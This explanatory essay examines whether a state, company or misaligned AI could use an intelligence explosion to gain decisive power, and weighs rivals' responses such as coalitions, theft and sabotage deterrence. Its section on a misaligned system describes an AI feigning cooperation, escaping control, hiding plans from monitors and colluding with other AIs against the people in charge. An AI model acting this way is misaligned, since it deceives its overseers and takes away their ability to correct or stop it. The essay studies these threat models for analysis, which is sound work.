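Kokotajlo disagrees in the forum discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argues that people take apart and copy products at human speed, so if the leader innovated 100 times as fast as usual, its products would be obsolete before anyone copied them. A six-month lead would then equal 50 years of ordinary progress. He thinks even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it were six months ahead in an intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

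Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo, it turned out, had been imagining a follower without superintelligence. They largely agreed that a follower whose AI was six months behind might copy much faster than people can, but still too slowly to keep up during the intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on a very fast explosion, and his example of Israel also requires a country with little computing capacity to get ahead of the United States, which he admits is unlikely.

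They still disagreed about how fast factories and robots could multiply. With a six-month lead, the leader's stock of them would grow by about 41% before the follower had equally good AI if it doubled every year, and 64-fold if it doubled every month. Davidson estimated that the stock would double about once a year just after AI can do all human work, though he later thought faster doubling more plausible.

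*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce its physical capital with present methods if human labour were no longer a limit. It also notes that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Their forecasts mostly assume that AI will resemble earlier technologies, so they don't refute Davidson, but nobody has seen an industrial economy double in a year.

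The country with the best AI might not win a contest for industrial dominance. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a country could lose the race to human-level AI and still win that contest. China is the obvious candidate because it has the world's largest manufacturing sector.

A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have resources no follower could match. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space. If it could not, expanding into space would preserve its lead but not enlarge it.

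### States, companies and AI systems

The four answers describe leads, but a lead is worth more to some actors than to others.

| | State | Company | Misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | Territory, taxes, armed forces, legal authority | Models, chips, specialists, investors' money | Its own abilities and the access its developer gives it |
| Usually lacks | The best models and the people who make them | Armed forces and the power to tax or legislate | Legal rights, physical force, permission to act alone |
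| Who could stop it | Other states | Its own government | Its developer |

#### Could a company do it?

In his 2014 comments in Grace's reading group, Christiano argued that an economically dominant company would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize the world's resources itself. He saw AI as better suited to production than to war, which requires large investments in people and equipment. He allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He considered this unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

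Davidson calculates that if a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. The world's productive capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, is worth about $400 trillion. But he estimates that each doubling would take a year, in which case the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. It would also have to keep its monopoly and persuade its government not to intervene. He judges this plausible but unlikely. However, it would be easier for a company than for a country to refuse to sell whatever would help others catch up.

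Suppliers might demand much of the profit. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson points out that ASML could refuse to work with the leading AI company unless it received a large share, since it could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo answers that a superintelligent system could steal ASML's data, outbid it for its suppliers, or bribe its staff. But a company that used hacking and bribery would no longer just be outgrowing its rivals, and it would give governments a reason to stop it.

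#### Christiano and Kokotajlo

When Kokotajlo first argued that a single project could gain a decisive advantage, Christiano agreed about states but not about companies. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano wrote that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead of others" and eventually win a war easily. With faster progress, this would take less time. A large state starts with a substantial share of the world's resources, so it needs to outgrow the others by much less than a company does.

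Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", all improved by AI, rather than going to war with the United States. The company would then have the state's army and taxes without having to build its own.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the favourite precedent for this. A participant in Grace's reading group notes that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men, and argues that two such cases are unlikely to be luck. Others object that the Spaniards had help from diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and from many local allies who wanted to be rid of their rulers. Kokotajlo accepts the point about allies but thinks it supports his case, because an AI system could exploit human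 quarrels in the same way.

Cortés and Pizarro show that a tiny group can conquer a much larger society. But the Aztecs and Incas had never met such an enemy, whereas modern governments know what AI companies are and can tax, regulate or nationalise them. Christiano's objection is therefore still strong in the case of a company that acts openly. It is weaker if officials already depend on the company, because they may not recognise its growing influence as a takeover.

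#### A misaligned system

Kokotajlo adds that the company he has in mind would usually have lost control to its own AI already. *Superintelligence 8* summarises a scenario from Bostrom's book in which researchers build an AI that keeps getting better at improving itself until it causes an intelligence explosion. The AI then makes a long-term plan, pretends to cooperate and escapes human control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the last stage.

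Such a system could skip several stages that hold back a company. It would not have to find customers or beat competitors, because its developer would already have bought the chips and might be running a million copies. But it would need three things, and a failure in any of them could end the attempt: access to computers that people could not turn off, a way to conceal its plans from whoever was monitoring it, and some means of affecting the physical world, such as money, weapons, robots or human helpers.

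For this system, the lead that matters is over the people and tools that monitor it. A rival company's model that is only a month behind offers little protection unless someone uses it to check this system. Kokotajlo thinks powerful AI systems might join together against the people in charge, in which case the rival model could make matters worse. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest systems, about ten minds could end up making almost all the important decisions.

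An AI system might also take risks that a government would refuse. A participant in Grace's group imagines the United States having the option, during its nuclear monopoly, to take a gamble with even odds of dominating the world or being destroyed. The United States would probably have declined, but an AI system that cared only about expected gains might accept if it considered the prize large enough.

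Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from this that an intelligence explosion could give the state leading the race a huge advantage in capability, but would also make losing control of the AI more likely, because developers would have less time to make each new system safe. If developers lost control, no government or company would have a decisive advantage, however far ahead its AI was.

### What rivals could do first

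Anyone who expects to lose if the leader becomes dominant has a reason to act before that happens, so the leader may have less time than its technological lead alone would indicate.

#### Coalitions and theft

Followers could join forces. By Davidson's formula, a leader with 25% of world output falls steadily further behind if the other 75% trade with one another and have equally good AI. Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry that part of it could later break away and outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could hold a bloc together. If the leader is a single country, its government can forbid part of it to break away.

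Theft would need less cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would reliably stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security experts at leading developers assume China has probably penetrated their companies already. Stealing the weights could eliminate a capability lead overnight, but it would not reduce a lead in chips or factories. Theft is therefore a better defence if the decisive lead is in capability than if it is in computing or industry.

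#### Sabotage and deterrence

A state that could not catch up might try to slow the leader down. It could corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre itself. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed using such threats as a deterrent, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). If every major power expects the others to sabotage any attempt at superintelligence, none should attempt to build it.

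Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could not stop AI progress permanently. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the enormous data centres that make good targets. AI may also help fix the flaws that saboteurs rely on, which would leave missile strikes as the only threat. A government might then misjudge what was inside a building, attack the wrong one, and start a nuclear war. Deterrence also works only if each side knows that the others take superintelligence seriously enough to attack.

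*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a race risks war between great powers. Rivals have more reason to stop a country by force as its claim that it is about to win becomes more convincing.

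#### How much time there is

In RAND's simulations, a weak response to a small gap works better than a strong response to a large one. In one set of runs, the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich before trying to slow its technical progress and restrict its hardware. This prevents a decisive outcome in over 90% of the runs in which the leader is pulling ahead through deployment and investment, but in only 12% of those with an intelligence explosion. The model includes no wars, alliances or third countries, so these percentages don't account for missile strikes or coalitions.

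Governments would also have less time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast, while people still think at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a far riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide. A government watching a rival's intelligence explosion might have to decide about as quickly, and with less information. The Americans had photographs of the missiles in 1962, but an AI developer can keep its best model secret.
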